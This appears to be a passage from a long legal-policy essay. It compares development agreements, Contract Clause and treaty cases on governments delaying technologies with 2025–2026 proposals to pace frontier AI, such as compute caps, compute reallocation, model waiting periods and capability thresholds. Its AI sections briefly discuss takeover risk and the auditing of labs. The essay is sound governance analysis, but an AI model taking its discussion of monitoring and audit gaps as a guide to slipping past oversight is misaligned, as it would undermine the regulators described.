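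Mosk treated a long delay that raised the builder's costs as a change in substance, while the majority asked only whether the units in the plan remained permitted. Neither suggested how long or how expensive a delay would have to be to count as a refusal.

### How builders started to bargain over time

The California legislature had dealt with part of the problem by 1984, though too late for a settlement signed in 1974. Mosk had written in *Avco* that only the legislature could make an exception for planned communities. It responded with a statute that lets a city or county sign a *development agreement*, a contract that freezes specified land-use rules for one project.

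The California Government Code's *Development Agreements* (2010) begins with the legislature's reasoning that uncertainty about approvals wastes resources, makes housing more expensive and discourages planning ahead. Every agreement must therefore state how long it lasts, what uses and density it permits, and the maximum height and size of buildings. The fixed duration addresses Mosk's worry that empty lots could stay under their old rules forever. The local government must also review the agreement at least once a year and may end it if the developer has not complied in good faith.

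The statute does not automatically fix Pardee's problem. Under *Government Code section 65866*, an agreement freezes the rules on permitted uses, density, design, improvement and construction standards unless the parties provide otherwise. The list does not include rate or timing, and neither did Pardee's judgment. The city may also apply new rules that do not conflict with the frozen ones, so a developer whose agreement did not mention timing would probably be open to a quota, as Pardee was.

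Elsewhere, the statute allows an agreement to require the developer to start or finish construction by certain dates. These deadlines protect the city if the developer is slow, but they don't protect the developer from delays by the city.

Lawyers for developers responded with timing clauses, many of which cite the Camarillo case. Law Insider, a website that collects contract language, has a version under *Timing of Development* that appears in ten agreements. In it, the developer and city state that the parties in the Camarillo case failed to provide for timing, and that they themselves intend to "cure that deficiency." Under the clause, later limits on the rate or sequence of building will not apply to the project, even if voters adopt them by initiative. The city also may not cap how many homes, buildings or square feet the developer builds each year, except as the agreement provides.

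Other clauses let the developer decide when to build. One in Law Insider's *Common use of Development Timing Clause in Contracts* gives the landowner a vested right to build in the order, at the rate and at the times the landowner thinks best. The stated reason is that these decisions depend on factors such as interest rates and demand, which the landowner does not control. Another clause on Law Insider gives the owner "the right, but not the obligation" to complete the project at a rate of its choosing, so the city cannot object if nothing is built for a while.

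These two designs might produce different results. Suppose a city stops all new sewer connections until it enlarges its treatment plant. Under a clause that excludes limits on "the rate or timing of development", the parties may dispute whether a sewer rule is such a limit. An owner with a right to build when it chooses has a simpler argument, that it can't build without a sewer.

An agreement can address delay and still leave a gap. One agreement in the City of Pleasanton's records specifically mentions later rules that would limit the rate of development. Another, described in a different Pleasanton document, frees the project from any later building moratorium that is "inconsistent with" the agreement. Paragraph 19 of Pardee's judgment used almost the same words, and the justices split over what they covered. The mention of moratoria helps the developer, but a city could still argue that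 a pause is consistent with a promise about uses and density.

Cities also negotiate exceptions in development agreements. The agreement in *North Murrieta Community, LLC v. City of Murrieta* let the city charge new fees if they applied generally and addressed effects that the old fees had not fully covered. The city later adopted such a fee, and a builder who had bought some of the land paid $541,497 in 2017.

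### What a timing clause cannot do

A timing clause that covers initiatives takes away the power that Camarillo's voters used in 1981. But voters can object at the start by forcing a referendum on the development agreement, because it is a legislative act. Perkins Coie's *2025 land use and development law case summaries* describes a limit on this right. In Livermore, a court held that an agreement was open to referendum because it included a new commitment to fund a park. The city then repealed its approval and approved the same agreement without the park provisions, which the Court of Appeal allowed.

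The timing clause also protects the developer only from the local government that signed the agreement. If a later state or federal law prevents the parties from complying with part of an agreement, the statute requires that part to be changed or suspended. However well the clause was drafted, the developer would still have to wait if the state legislature halted construction. State lawmakers can also help developers who have no timing clause. According to the Manteca Bulletin's *State Bars Manteca, Other Cities From Slowing Home Building*, a law signed in 2019 effectively suspended that city's growth cap through 2030.

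For years it was unclear whether the agreements were enforceable, because a second holding in *Avco* seemed to threaten them. The company had sold the county some beachfront cheaply, and it claimed that the county had promised in return to let it develop the 74-acre tract. Mosk doubted that the county had made such a promise. Even if it had, he wrote, the promise would be unenforceable, because a government may not contract away its police power.

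*Santa Margarita Area Residents Together v. San Luis Obispo County*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in 2000, tested the issue. The owner of a 13,800-acre ranch wanted to build 550 homes, a golf course and a lodge, and to keep most of the land as open space or farmland. After a mediation, the county agreed to freeze its zoning and other land-use rules for up to five years while it reviewed the owner's detailed plans. The county did not promise to approve the plans, and the owner gained no right to build.

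A residents' group argued that the parties had signed too early, before anyone had designed or approved a building, and that the freeze surrendered the county's police power. The court rejected both arguments. It read the statute as the legislature's response to *Avco*, intended to let governments commit when a developer has to invest heavily, which may be long before construction. It also held that the county had not surrendered its police power, because the county could still reject the plans and the freeze would end.

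In *Court Rules Development Agreements Are Constitutional* (CP&DR, 2000), the developer's lawyer said this was the first case to uphold the statute directly on that point. The residents' lawyer called the decision "horrible" because it let a county commit to a density without any environmental review. The California Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2001, although Justice Mosk voted to take it.

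## Can a government bind itself not to slow a technology down?

A timing clause does little if the next council or legislature can override it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), Justice Souter traced this problem to William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who wrote that no Parliament could bind a later one because each had the same absolute authority. American legislatures are less free because the Constitution limits them. Its Contract Clause forbids any state to pass a "Law impairing the Obligation of Contracts," and in 1810 the Supreme Court relied on that clause to stop Georgia from taking back land that an earlier legislature had granted.

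States could therefore bind their successors by making contracts, and judges began to worry about how much a state might sign away.

### A lottery with 22 years to run

In 1867 Mississippi gave a company a 25-year charter to run lotteries, for $5,000 up front and $1,000 a year. The next year the state adopted a new constitution that barred the legislature from authorizing lotteries, and in 1870 the legislature in effect repealed the charter. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the company argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the state had broken its contract.

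Chief Justice Waite agreed that the charter's wording was clear enough to promise 25 years. The company lost because the legislature had no power to make that promise. Lotteries affected public morals, and a legislature "cannot bargain away the police power of a State." Waite wrote that anyone who accepted a lottery charter did so on the understanding that the people could take it back, "whether it be paid for or not."

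If a state may end a business it has promised to allow, it may presumably also delay one for the same kind of reason. But Waite said in the ruling that the Constitution still protected contracts about property, and he admitted that these were not always easy to tell from contracts about governing. He found lotteries an easy case because he considered gambling wrong in itself, and most people don't see a new technology that way.

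In 1885 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company's exclusive right to supply a city with gas for lighting became a protected contract once the company had performed the service. The state could not simply give the business to a rival, though it kept its police power.

Promises also fail when they are vague. Mississippi had given a railroad company the right to set its own charges "from time to time," and the company argued that the state could no longer limit them. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Stone v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1886), holding that a state gives up that power only in "words of positive grant" or their legal equivalent. Judges now call this the unmistakability doctrine. It would have weakened any argument by the developer Pardee that the city of Camarillo had surrendered its power over the rate of building.

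### Forty dollars a month

Unlike those cases, none of which was about a delay, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934) was almost entirely about one.

The Blaisdells owned a 14-room house in Minneapolis, where they lived in three rooms and offered the others for rent. When they fell behind on their mortgage, the lender foreclosed and bought the house in May 1932 for $3,700.98. Minnesota law gave them a year to buy it back, but they could not find a new loan in the Depression and were about to lose a house worth about $6,000. In April 1933 the legislature allowed courts to extend the period for buying back a foreclosed property, though never past May 1, 1935. A judge gave the Blaisdells the full extension on the condition that they pay the lender the fair rent of $40 a month.

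The lender argued that Minnesota had impaired its contract, but the Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes relied on an old distinction between what a contract requires and the remedy for enforcing it. A state may change the remedy, including its timing, if the creditor's substantial rights survive. Here the debt was intact, interest kept running, and the lender would still have taken the house if the Blaisdells had not paid by the new deadline. Hughes also observed that most mortgage lenders were banks, insurers and similar companies, which wanted repayment rather than a home.

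He also said that the emergency had to be real, the conditions had to be reasonable, and the law could not validly outlast the emergency or be extended until it virtually destroyed the contracts.

The $40 a month came to $960 over two years, or about 12 percent a year of the $4,056.39 that the lender had spent on the house by then, although some of it had to go on taxes and insurance. The people who benefited from the delay therefore paid the lender for waiting. Pardee had no such income while it competed for permits.

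Justice Sutherland's dissent is strongest on history. After the Revolution, states had helped debtors by suspending debt collection and delaying lawsuits, and he argued that the framers wrote the Contract Clause to stop this. Even Luther Martin of Maryland, an opponent of the clause, read it this way, and he voted against it because he feared a state could no longer give its debtors "a moment's indulgence" in a calamity. Hughes did not really rebut this history. He answered that the framers' understanding could not settle how the clause applied to a modern economy, and that courts had long read a reserved power to protect the public into every contract.

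In *Louisville Joint Stock Land Bank v. Radford* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal law that helped indebted farmers by taking away some of the lender's substantive rights in the property. The Court contrasted that law with state moratoria, which had mainly postponed enforcement on the assumption that payment in full, with interest, would compensate the lender.

That assumption works for a mortgage because interest fairly compensates for late payment. It works less well for a builder whose costs rise during the wait, and it may fail completely for a company whose product will be obsolete in three years.

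### What a state has to show today

The current test comes from a dispute over life insurance. Mark Sveen bought a policy in 1998 and named his wife, Kaye Melin, as the beneficiary. In 2002 Minnesota passed a law under which divorce automatically cancels a spouse's designation as beneficiary. The couple divorced in 2007, Sveen died in 2011 without changing the policy, and both Melin and his children claimed the money. Melin argued that the state could not apply the law to a policy bought before it passed.

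Melin lost eight to one in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sveen v. Melin* (2018). Justice Kagan explained that a court first asks whether the law substantially impairs a contract, considering how far it undermines the bargain, whether it upsets reasonable expectations, and whether the affected person can protect or restore the lost right. If the impairment is substantial, the court asks whether the law is an appropriate and reasonable way to advance a significant and legitimate public purpose.

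Kagan decided the case on the first question alone. She reasoned that most people would not want an ex-spouse to collect their life insurance, that nobody can count on a divorce court to leave a beneficiary in place, and that Sveen could have restored Melin as beneficiary by sending his insurer a form.

A builder who faces a quota has no such form to send. But if the contract does not mention timing, the builder will struggle to show that it reasonably expected to build at its own pace, particularly in California after *Pardee*. An express timing clause makes the impairment much easier to prove. The state would then have to justify the delay, and judges may examine its reasons more closely than they did in the Minnesota case, because a state that cancels its own promises has an interest in the result. Souter noted in *Winstar* that the Court had applied heightened scrutiny to such a case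 in 1977.

The developer might not be able to bring a Contract Clause claim under section 1983, the federal statute for suing local governments that violate constitutional rights. According to the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for property owners, federal appeals courts disagree about whether the statute allows such claims. The foundation asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter and the Court declined, so for now the answer depends on where the property is.

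### When Congress changes the rules

The Contract Clause restricts the states, not Congress, so a company that relied on a federal promise needs a different argument. Three savings and loan associations successfully made one in *Winstar*.

Savings and loans, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money to home buyers at fixed rates. When interest rates rose in the late 1970s and early 1980s, many had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and about 435 failed between 1981 and 1983. The federal deposit insurance fund could not afford to close every insolvent thrift, so regulators persuaded healthier thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones.

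The failing thrifts owed far more than they owned, so regulators attracted buyers with an accounting promise. A buyer could record the difference between what it paid and what the assets were worth as "supervisory goodwill" and count it toward the capital reserves that every thrift had to hold. After Congress forbade the practice in 1989, two of the three thrifts that later sued no longer had enough capital, and regulators seized and liquidated them.

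Seven justices held that the government owed damages. Souter, writing for four of them on the main points, stressed that the thrifts claimed only that the government had agreed to cover their losses if the law changed, and were not trying to block the new law. He borrowed Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of someone who makes a binding promise that it will rain tomorrow. That person cannot control the weather but has taken the risk of a dry day.

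This let Souter avoid the unmistakability doctrine. The contract left Congress free to regulate thrifts, so it did not surrender the kind of power that a government can give up only in unmistakable terms. He would apply the doctrine when paying the claim would cancel the law's effect, as when a company with a promised tax exemption sues to get its taxes back.

Justice Scalia, joined by two others, reached the same result but thought this reasoning too easy, because almost any contract about the future can be described as a promise to pay if things go wrong. He applied the doctrine and found the promise clear enough to satisfy it. His objection seems logically right, though it rarely changes who wins. Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Ginsburg dissented and would have let the government rely on the doctrine. Souter replied that if it could, companies would charge the government more for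 every contract to cover the risk that it would pass a law to escape its obligations.

The government also invoked the rule from *Stone*, that a legislature cannot bargain away its power. Souter answered that a promise to pay for a change in the law leaves the legislature free to change it. Under the two cases, a government cannot give up its power to regulate by contract, but it can agree to compensate the other party if it uses that power.

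He acknowledged that such promises may "indirectly deter needed governmental regulation by raising its costs." A legislature that would owe a billion dollars if it passed a safety rule may decide not to pass it.

One federal contract came very close to a promise about the timing of a technology. In December 1985 NASA agreed to use its "best efforts" to launch ten of Hughes Communications' satellites on the space shuttle. According to the Federal Circuit's decision in *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. United States* (2001), the contract required NASA to continue those efforts until it had launched all ten or until September 30, 1994, whichever came first. The shuttle *Challenger* exploded the next month, and President Reagan later stopped commercial shuttle launches.

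A trial court held that Hughes could not recover damages because the President had made the decision. The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling in *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. U.S.* (1993). By Souter's later summary, it reasoned that NASA had promised to bear the cost of changes in launch priority and scheduling, though not to keep its launch policy. In 2001 the Federal Circuit upheld an award of $102,680,625.

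The parties can also put the risk of regulatory change on the company. Investors in another thrift, led by an unrelated Alfred Hughes, lost because an appeals court held that they had accepted that risk in the express terms of their contract. When the investors asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* defended it.

### Europe's unannounced moratorium

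The American claimants all relied on a contract, but a government can violate world trade law simply by taking too long.

In the late 1990s the European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops without passing a law to that effect. Companies could still apply and officials still processed applications, but in June 1999 five member states declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labeling and traceability. No application received final approval for years. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where the EU denied that any moratorium existed and attributed the delays to the circumstances of each application.

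The WTO panel in *EC-Biotech* (2006) found that the EU had imposed a general de facto moratorium on biotech approvals from June 1999 to August 2003. WTO members have agreed to complete their health and safety approval procedures "without undue delay," and the panel held that the EU had broken this commitment. It read the phrase to mean that officials must not lose time without justification, so the reason for a delay mattered more than its length. American judges take a similar approach to town moratoria, asking whether the council did the study it promised.

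The EU argued that it needed to be cautious because the science was still developing. The panel did not accept this as a reason for making no decision. Regulators who are unsure can refuse a product, approve it with conditions, or adopt a provisional measure and revisit it. The panel did accept that if new evidence emerged that bore on every product awaiting approval, it might be reasonable to suspend all the approvals while scientists assessed the evidence.

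The panel expressly declined to decide whether genetically modified crops were safe. It could avoid the question because it treated the moratorium as a decision about how to run the approval procedure, which did not need a scientific risk assessment. Six member states had also banned particular crops that the EU had already approved. The panel judged those bans by a different rule and found that they lacked an adequate risk assessment. The moratorium, which restricted timing, and the bans, which restricted content, therefore failed for different reasons.

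Companies that had lost years of sales received no money, because WTO remedies apply only to future conduct. A government that loses must change its measures to comply with WTO rules or face trade retaliation. The EU had started approving crops again by the time of the ruling, so the panel made no recommendation about the general moratorium.

### An end date for Germany's reactors

Germany's nuclear phase-out raised the opposite problem, because the law there changed the date by which a technology had to stop.

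In 2002 the German parliament banned new nuclear plants and gave each existing one a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. A company could transfer unused amounts from one plant to another. The law set no closing dates. In late 2010 a new government raised each allowance, by enough to keep the plants open for 12 more years on average. In the summer of 2011, after the Fukushima disaster that March, parliament canceled the increases and gave every reactor a closing date, with the last three due to shut by the end of 2022.

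E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state company Vattenfall challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld most of it in December 2016. The court held that parliament could bring forward the end of nuclear power in response to Fukushima, even without new evidence about the safety of German plants, because public acceptance of such a dangerous technology was a legitimate political concern. It also held that the state had not expropriated the companies, because it had not acquired anything from them, and that they could not claim compensation for losing the extra electricity allowances granted in 2010.

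The court found two faults in the law that Parliament had to remedy. The fixed closing dates prevented RWE and Vattenfall from using up the amounts they had received in 2002. Some companies had also invested in their plants during the few months when the 2010 extension was in force, trusting that it would last.

Camarillo had promised homes and Germany had promised electricity, both without a date. A date imposed later can leave a company unable to use part of what it was promised, a problem neither side quite faced in *Pardee*. The German court let the date stand but protected the quantity, which is a better answer than asking whether the rule is "only" about timing.

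In 2020 the constitutional court rejected parliament's first attempt at compensation. Vattenfall had also brought an arbitration claim in 2012 under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, asking for about €4.7 billion. The German government settled with all the companies in March 2021 for about €2.43 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.425 billion and RWE €880 million. The payments for unused electricity came to about €33 per megawatt-hour. Vattenfall dropped its claim as part of the deal, so the arbitrators never decided whether the phase-out had violated the treaty.

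Parliament moved the end date again during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, letting the last three reactors run until April 15, 2023.

### Promises to foreign investors

Thousands of investment treaties let a foreign company take a government to arbitration, as Vattenfall did. These treaties usually require compensation for expropriation, including regulation that has the same effect. Arbitrators have limited this requirement through the police powers doctrine, under which a government does not owe compensation merely because a genuine, nondiscriminatory regulation for a public purpose has cost an investor money.

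In *Methanex Corporation v. United States* (2005), a Canadian producer of methanol, an ingredient of the gasoline additive MTBE, claimed about $970 million over California's ban on the additive. After MTBE turned up in its drinking water, California ordered it out of gasoline by the end of 2002, and later postponed the deadline by a year. The tribunal rejected the whole claim and said that regulation of this kind is not expropriation unless the government had given the investor a specific commitment to refrain from it. This is the main exception to the doctrine, and it did not apply to Methanex, which had received no such commitment and had entered a market where governments were well known to review and restrict chemicals constantly.

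Investors therefore ask for the commitment in writing. A *stabilization clause* is a contract term that protects a project from later changes in the law. Some versions freeze the rules for the project, much as a development agreement does. Others allow the new rules to apply but require the government to restore the investor's financial position, which is closer to the promise in *Winstar*.

*AGIP v. Congo* (1979) tested a clause of the first type. When Congo nationalized its fuel distributors in 1974, it spared the subsidiary of the Italian oil company AGIP, which sold the state half the shares. In return, the government promised not to apply certain laws that would change the subsidiary's status as a private company. A year later it nationalized the subsidiary. The arbitrators held Congo liable. They thought the promise left the country's sovereignty intact, because it only prevented Congo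 from relying on the change against AGIP, and Congo could still apply its laws to everyone to whom it had made no such promise.

Neither award was about a mere delay, so they are only indirect evidence of how arbitrators would treat a slowdown. The police powers doctrine would probably cover a general pause with a real public purpose, but probably not one that broke a written promise about a project's pace.

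Critics object that stabilization clauses are most common where governments are poorest and so least able to pay. A clause in a mining contract may run for decades, and a later government may have to compensate the mine for obeying an environmental law that every other business must obey without compensation. Souter's worry that such payments would deter regulation is therefore more serious for poor governments.

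### Who pays for the wait

In most of these cases the government kept its power to delay or stop the activity. No court ordered NASA to launch the satellites or Germany to keep its reactors open. When payment was in dispute, who bore the loss usually depended on what the government had promised. Methanex had no promise and bore its own losses. Hughes Communications had a contract that covered launch scheduling, and taxpayers compensated it. The Blaisdells' lender had a contract with private borrowers, who paid rent for the extra time.

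The Contract Clause is a partial exception. Courts that find a violation have traditionally declared the law void as applied to the contract instead of awarding damages. A state that loses such a case can no longer impose its delay on that developer, whereas the federal government can keep the new law after losing a case like *Winstar* if it pays damages. This may be part of why judges insist that states cannot sell their police power, since the buyer would own an exemption from the law.

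The *EC-Biotech* dispute fits least well. The EU had promised other governments that it would decide promptly, and it was not allowed to keep delaying by paying compensation. The companies that had waited were not parties to that promise and received nothing.

A government that wants to stay free to slow down a technology, including AI, can therefore draft its agreements so that the company bears the risk of new rules, as regulators apparently did with Alfred Hughes's thrift. If it has to offer more, it can promise to pay the company for delays, up to a fixed limit. An open-ended promise is dangerous because officials sign it when a delay seems unlikely, and their successors learn what it will cost when they need one.

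## Which proposed limits on AI development restrict timing, and which restrict content?

A government that has kept its freedom to slow AI down still has to decide what to limit. In 2025 and 2026, people proposed limits on the amount of computation in a training run, the share of a company's chips that may be used to develop better models, the use of new models in research, and how capable a model may be.

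In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published a set of tentative proposals called *How to pace the US frontier*. It defines pacing as moderating when companies develop AIs "above a specified capability level." The definition is worded as a limit on timing, but applying it requires someone to specify the capability level, which is a statement about content. Camarillo's limit of 400 homes a year, by contrast, didn't require the city to decide how advanced a home was.

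The T(x) test also depends on how x is described. For AI, x might be a training run of a certain size, a particular use of a model, or a model with certain abilities. A rule could delay a large training run for years without delaying the abilities it would have produced, if developers found a way to get them from smaller runs.

### A ceiling on each training run

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress toward superintelligence but leave today's AI applications in use. *Article IV*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the detailed training rules.

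Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one. Without the lower ceiling, a company that already had a frontier model could use up to 10²⁴ FLOP in a single run to improve it.

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are allowed under supervision. Before a run starts, the government responsible for the developer must report it to an international agency, the ISIA, supply the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and let the agency's staff examine the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the developer may proceed. During the run, the agency can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behavior. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report.

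These ceilings are very low by current standards. A run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the example used earlier for a plausible frontier run, is 350 times the limit. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, would exceed it, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. The agreement would therefore end frontier training runs rather than just slow their growth.

Scher and colleagues set the limit low because, they write, nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce particularly dangerous abilities, and they would rather set it too low than too high. They count FLOP mostly because governments can verify it. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and inspectors can find the chips and monitor how people use them. They do not claim to have settled whether FLOP is the right measure.

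A limit on capability would be harder to enforce in advance than a limit on compute. An inspector can use the number of chips and the planned duration to estimate a training run's FLOP before it starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. That may be too late if the government fears the model itself.

The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each ran at 40 percent of its top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, someone with a hidden set of that size could cheat only very slowly, taking about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

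Article IV is a conditional rule, although a developer who read it alone could easily mistake it for a permanent ban, because it gives no date on which a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP becomes lawful. The agreement's technical staff may change the ceilings, and its Executive Council may grant exceptions by a two-thirds vote for activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Scher and colleagues also describe the agreement as a postponement, potentially for decades, until developers can build superintelligence safely.

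The 30-day review is also conditional rather than a fixed waiting period, because the agency can extend it any number of times. A government that thinks the delay is excessive can only appeal.

If x is a capability rather than a run, the ceiling alone does not fix T(x), because better algorithms can achieve the same capability with fewer FLOP, so the agreement also prohibits some research on algorithms.

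### Limits on what a company does with its chips

A government can instead limit the share of a company's computing that goes to making models more capable. This policy, called compute reallocation, does not cap the size of a training run.

The August proposals from the AI Futures Project would require a frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its computing to serve customers with finished models and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for work on capabilities. Auditors with wide access to the company would check the figures. The company would also agree not to train on its customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because otherwise it could improve its next model while appearing only to serve customers.

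The publication requirement exists because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much research is both. If a company must publish the code and results, it has little reason to do secret capability work in the safety share, since it would pay the full cost of the computing and its rivals would get the results free. The group admits that companies might avoid using their production code in research they have to publish, which would make the research less useful. It suggests starting with a floor of about 5 percent and raising it to about 25 percent if the rules seem to work.

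In November 2026, two members of the group turned this into a simpler scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). The paper proposed that companies disclose how they use their computing and then shift it away from capability research. In its main example of a cap, capability research could use no more than 15 percent of a company's computing from January 2027.

The company would first log who ran each job, on which chips and for how long. It would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, since an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one. Any job that improves capabilities would count toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. Larsen and Dean concede that they cannot define this category precisely.

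Finally, the company would publish the shares and an independent auditor would verify them. In the fuller version on their website, Dean and Larsen suggest that the company report every two weeks and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities. Companies have begun to release some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company divides its computing, although self-reported figures are not a substitute for an independent audit.

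The effect on timing is easy to calculate for a single run. The earlier example used 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days. Suppose a company has a million such chips and may use a share s of them on capabilities. If it put the whole share into this one run, the run would take 10/s days:

- With 64 percent, the share in Larsen and Dean's illustration of a company under no limit, it would take about 16 days.
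- With the 15 percent cap, it would take about 67 days.
- With the 5 percent that the August floors leave, it would take 200 days.

A real company would also need some of its share for experiments, so the wait would be longer. But for any share above zero the run eventually finishes, which makes compute reallocation a timing rule. It resembles Camarillo's quota more closely than any other proposal here, with the difference that a company can shorten its wait by buying more chips. (A builder could not get a bigger quota by buying more land.)

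If the share is zero, the run never finishes. The AI Futures Project also includes this version, as a floor of 100 percent for serving customers. It calls the measure a temporary pause and a stopgap until the government is ready with something better. The pause would be a timing rule if it had a fixed end date. Otherwise it would be conditional, because it would last until officials had prepared the replacement.

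The 25 percent minimum for safety research influences what companies produce while they wait, so it goes beyond timing. Petaluma's points for including low-income homes similarly influenced what builders produced.

### How much delay would the shares buy?

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by about a year. The term refers to the period when AI systems improve their successors so quickly that capabilities rise sharply. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

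Such an estimate requires assumptions like those in the August paper's modeling. The AI Futures Project assumed that its floors began only when AI could do all of a company's software engineering, that the remaining 5 percent of computing went to capabilities, and that the published safety research would accidentally help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of computing would. For the baseline without floors, it used the median settings of two of its own forecasters. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the model can't be checked against a past case.

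An estimate like this depends most on how much progress relies on chips. If automated researchers can find better methods with few experiments, cutting the computing a company uses to improve capabilities by three quarters will slow it less than estimated. If progress is limited mainly by experiments, the cut might delay it by more than a year.

The extra time may also come too early. The AI Futures Project observes that a constant share provides most of it while models are still relatively weak. It would prefer to have the time later, when the dangers are greater and more capable AIs could help with safety research. Larsen and Dean think one year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

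### Making a new model wait

A waiting period restricts what a company may do with a finished model, but not the size of training runs. Under one of the August proposals, companies could use an AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, but they could sell newer models to the public immediately. Outsiders would therefore get to use new models before the company's own researchers did. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage because it would give society time to react.

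The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported a shorter version. In his November essay, Amodei recommended that Congress impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to Diario TI, the wait would apply to a model much more capable than its predecessors, the company could still use the model for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own 14-day wait also exempts safety work.

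These are timing rules. If x is the use of a particular model in capability research, T(x) is the date the model finished training plus nine months, 90 days or 14 days. Amodei's version is a little less certain because the wait can be extended. An agency that kept extending it would delay the model's use roughly as the Tahoe planners delayed the lot owners by replacing one moratorium with another.

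A small drafting change would turn a waiting period into a content rule. The AI Futures Project mentions an alternative in which companies could do AI research only with models that score below a fixed limit on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Companies could not use a higher-scoring model for this research, however old it was, unless the government raised the limit.

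If a company takes 180 days to build each new model and its researchers can keep using the older model during a wait, a 14-day wait adds at most 8 percent to the building time, and a 90-day wait adds at most 50 percent. If automation cuts the building time to 30 days, the same waits could add up to 47 percent and 300 percent. The rule therefore has the most effect when progress is fastest. The AI Futures Project thinks this might also win over people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, since the rule would have little effect if they are right.

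A waiting period would probably have a modest effect today. The AI safety nonprofit METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If so, a company that gave up AI help entirely would still progress at a little over half its present speed. A waiting period would slow it less, because it takes away only the help of the newest models.

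Another weakness of the 14-day wait is that outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic keeps to it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post, objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as capability research and which as safety. It makes a similar point about the company's six-week postponement of its next training run, since nobody outside saw the original date. It adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for investors. The filing suggests that the company did postpone something, because a false statement there would carry legal risk, but it also means that the November announcement was not entirely new.

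To address problems of this kind, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun to admit some. The blogger thezvi welcomed the idea in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but reported that AI companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

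The six-week postponement is a conditional limit rather than a fixed waiting period, because Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its safety work by January. Anthropic therefore both sets the condition and decides when that condition is met. The limit is also partial, since smaller research projects continued at Anthropic during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

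### Stopping at a level of capability

Amodei also wants the law to directly control how fast the most advanced AI develops, using capability thresholds, which he prefers to caps on computing power. According to Diario TI, regulators could block the training or use of a model that crossed a threshold unless the company had made matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he gives no values for them in his essay.

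A threshold has an advantage over a computing cap because it lets a company continue as soon as its safeguards are good enough, whereas a cap slows careful and careless companies equally. But a threshold makes T(x) less certain, because it depends on when the agency accepts the safeguards.

The safeguards that OpenAI wants at each threshold would work in much the same way. Its limit on how far AI can surpass people is different, because it would apply even to an AI that perfectly shared human values. OpenAI argues that something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

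Better safeguards alone might not lift the limit relative to people. OpenAI says this limit could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety grow. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quoted Altman's view that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. If society decided that some level was too high, T(x) for a model at that level would be infinite. The limit relative to people is the closest either company comes to proposing a content rule, though OpenAI says it changes over time.

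The AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer to limit risk instead of capability. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would combine their estimates into a weighted average. The company would have to keep that average below a maximum, such as 1 percent a month. The group acknowledges that this is an enormous risk. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

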